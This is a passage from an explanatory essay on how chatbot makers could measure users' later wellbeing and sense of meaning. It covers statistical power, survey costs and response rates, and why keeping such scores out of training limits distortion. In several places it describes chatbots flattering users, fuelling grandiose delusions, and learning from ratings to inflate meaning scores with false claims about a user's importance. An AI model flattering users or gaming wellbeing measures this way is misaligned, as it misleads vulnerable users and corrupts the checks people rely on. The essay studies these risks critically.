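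Surveying users later helps somewhat, because delusions sometimes collapse, and a user who once reported a sense of purpose might then report despair. But a company that surveys users only once, after a month, could easily do so before the collapse.

People who favour reflective methods can reply that these methods don't involve asking about a feeling of significance. In the interview for a values card, people give specifics, such as the moments Martin values when a friend admits something difficult. A chatbot can't produce those moments by telling him he is a genius. If he wrote the card before he started using the chatbot, the company could ask him six months later how often those moments still happen.

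This reply deals well with simple flattery, but specific answers can also be deluded. A person who believes he is about to overturn physics could describe in detail what he attends to while working on his theory. An outsider would have to check whether the theory was any good, and the company would then be measuring truth as well as meaning. Nobody has tested whether a measure built on values cards is hard to inflate, or whether raising it improves anyone's life.

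### What it costs to detect a small effect

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable example of what a company might want to detect. It is about as much as a two-week break from AI reduced loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. With an effect of that size, a random person from the better-off group would be doing better than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time. The earlier rule of thumb, $16/d^2$ people per group for an effect of $d$ standard deviations, is a rounded form of

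$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With $d = 0.1$, the study needs about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in all, to answer the follow-up.

At the 95% response rate that Luettgau and colleagues achieved, each group would need to start with about 1,650 people. But they recruited from a paid research panel and offered £18 an hour for the second survey. If only 10% of ordinary users answered, each group would need to start with 15,700 people.

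Published trials are often designed to find larger effects. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of personalized chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) aimed for 380 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. They used a stricter significance threshold because they measured many outcomes. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with the same design would require nine times as many people, or 3,420 per group.

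Money isn't the main obstacle for a large company. At £18 an hour, a ten-minute survey of 3,140 people costs about £9,400. But keeping people involved takes more effort. The nutrition chatbot trial in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) asked participants to log their meals daily, use the chatbot at least five times a week and fill in a weekly questionnaire about their emotions. The researchers gave out vouchers every week for seven weeks and doubled the last one.

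Thumbs ratings are far more plentiful than measures of later wellbeing and meaning. A chatbot that answered a billion messages a day would get six million free ratings a day if users rated 0.6% of its answers, as the programmers in Google's logs did.

The delay in measuring later wellbeing is also a problem. Meta released a new version of its character chatbot about once a month and tested each for seven days. If it had waited a month to see how users were doing, the results would have arrived about when the next version was due.

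### A target or a periodic check

These drawbacks matter much more for training than for testing. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated comparisons to train each of their advisers. To replace them with comparisons of how two real users fared over a month, a company would need follow-ups from as many as 20,000 people for one kind of advice. Each answer would also cover hundreds of replies, making it hard to tell which ones had helped or harmed the user. A periodic test only has to show whether people using the new version are doing better or worse than people using the old one, and a few thousand answers might be enough.

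A measure is also easier to trust if the chatbot wasn't trained on it. If the company kept meaning scores out of training and looked at them only before a release, training wouldn't directly teach the chatbot to raise those scores with false claims about a user's importance.

A chatbot could still learn to be grandiose indirectly, from ratings. It might then score well on a measure of meaning for the same reason that users liked it. A measure of meaning therefore needs to be combined with others that grandiosity wouldn't raise, such as contact with friends, sleep, or whether the person's beliefs are true.

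Repeated checks also distort a measure somewhat, because a company will tend to release the versions that score best. The effect is much weaker than in training. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions on 1,570 people each. By chance alone, the top scorer will land about 0.04 standard deviations above the average of the ten. The company would slightly overestimate that version, and a second test of it would probably expose the error.

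Anderson and colleagues suggest using voluntary follow-ups first to evaluate a chatbot, and training it on them only after researchers have validated them. They also want companies to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update, and to compare results between groups of users in case a chatbot challenges some people and flatters others.

No maker of a general chatbot or AI companion appears to have reported training on users' later wellbeing or making a release depend on it. OpenAI's release tests for emotional reliance grade what the model writes. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that is a form of approval. Companies have made a small start with benchmarks. Building Humane Tech mentions a case study of one production codebase that runs HumaneBench, and the MIT Media Lab invites companies to test their models on ImpactBench.

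Companies run outcome studies as research. OpenAI took part in the four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab. Google DeepMind ran a study in which 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. In that study, Akbulut and colleagues asked whether people regretted what they had told the chatbot. They found that feelings of closeness to it and opinions of its usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalized. A company that launched a memory feature and only tracked its users' answers over the following week could easily have credited the feature with changes that came mostly from repeated use.
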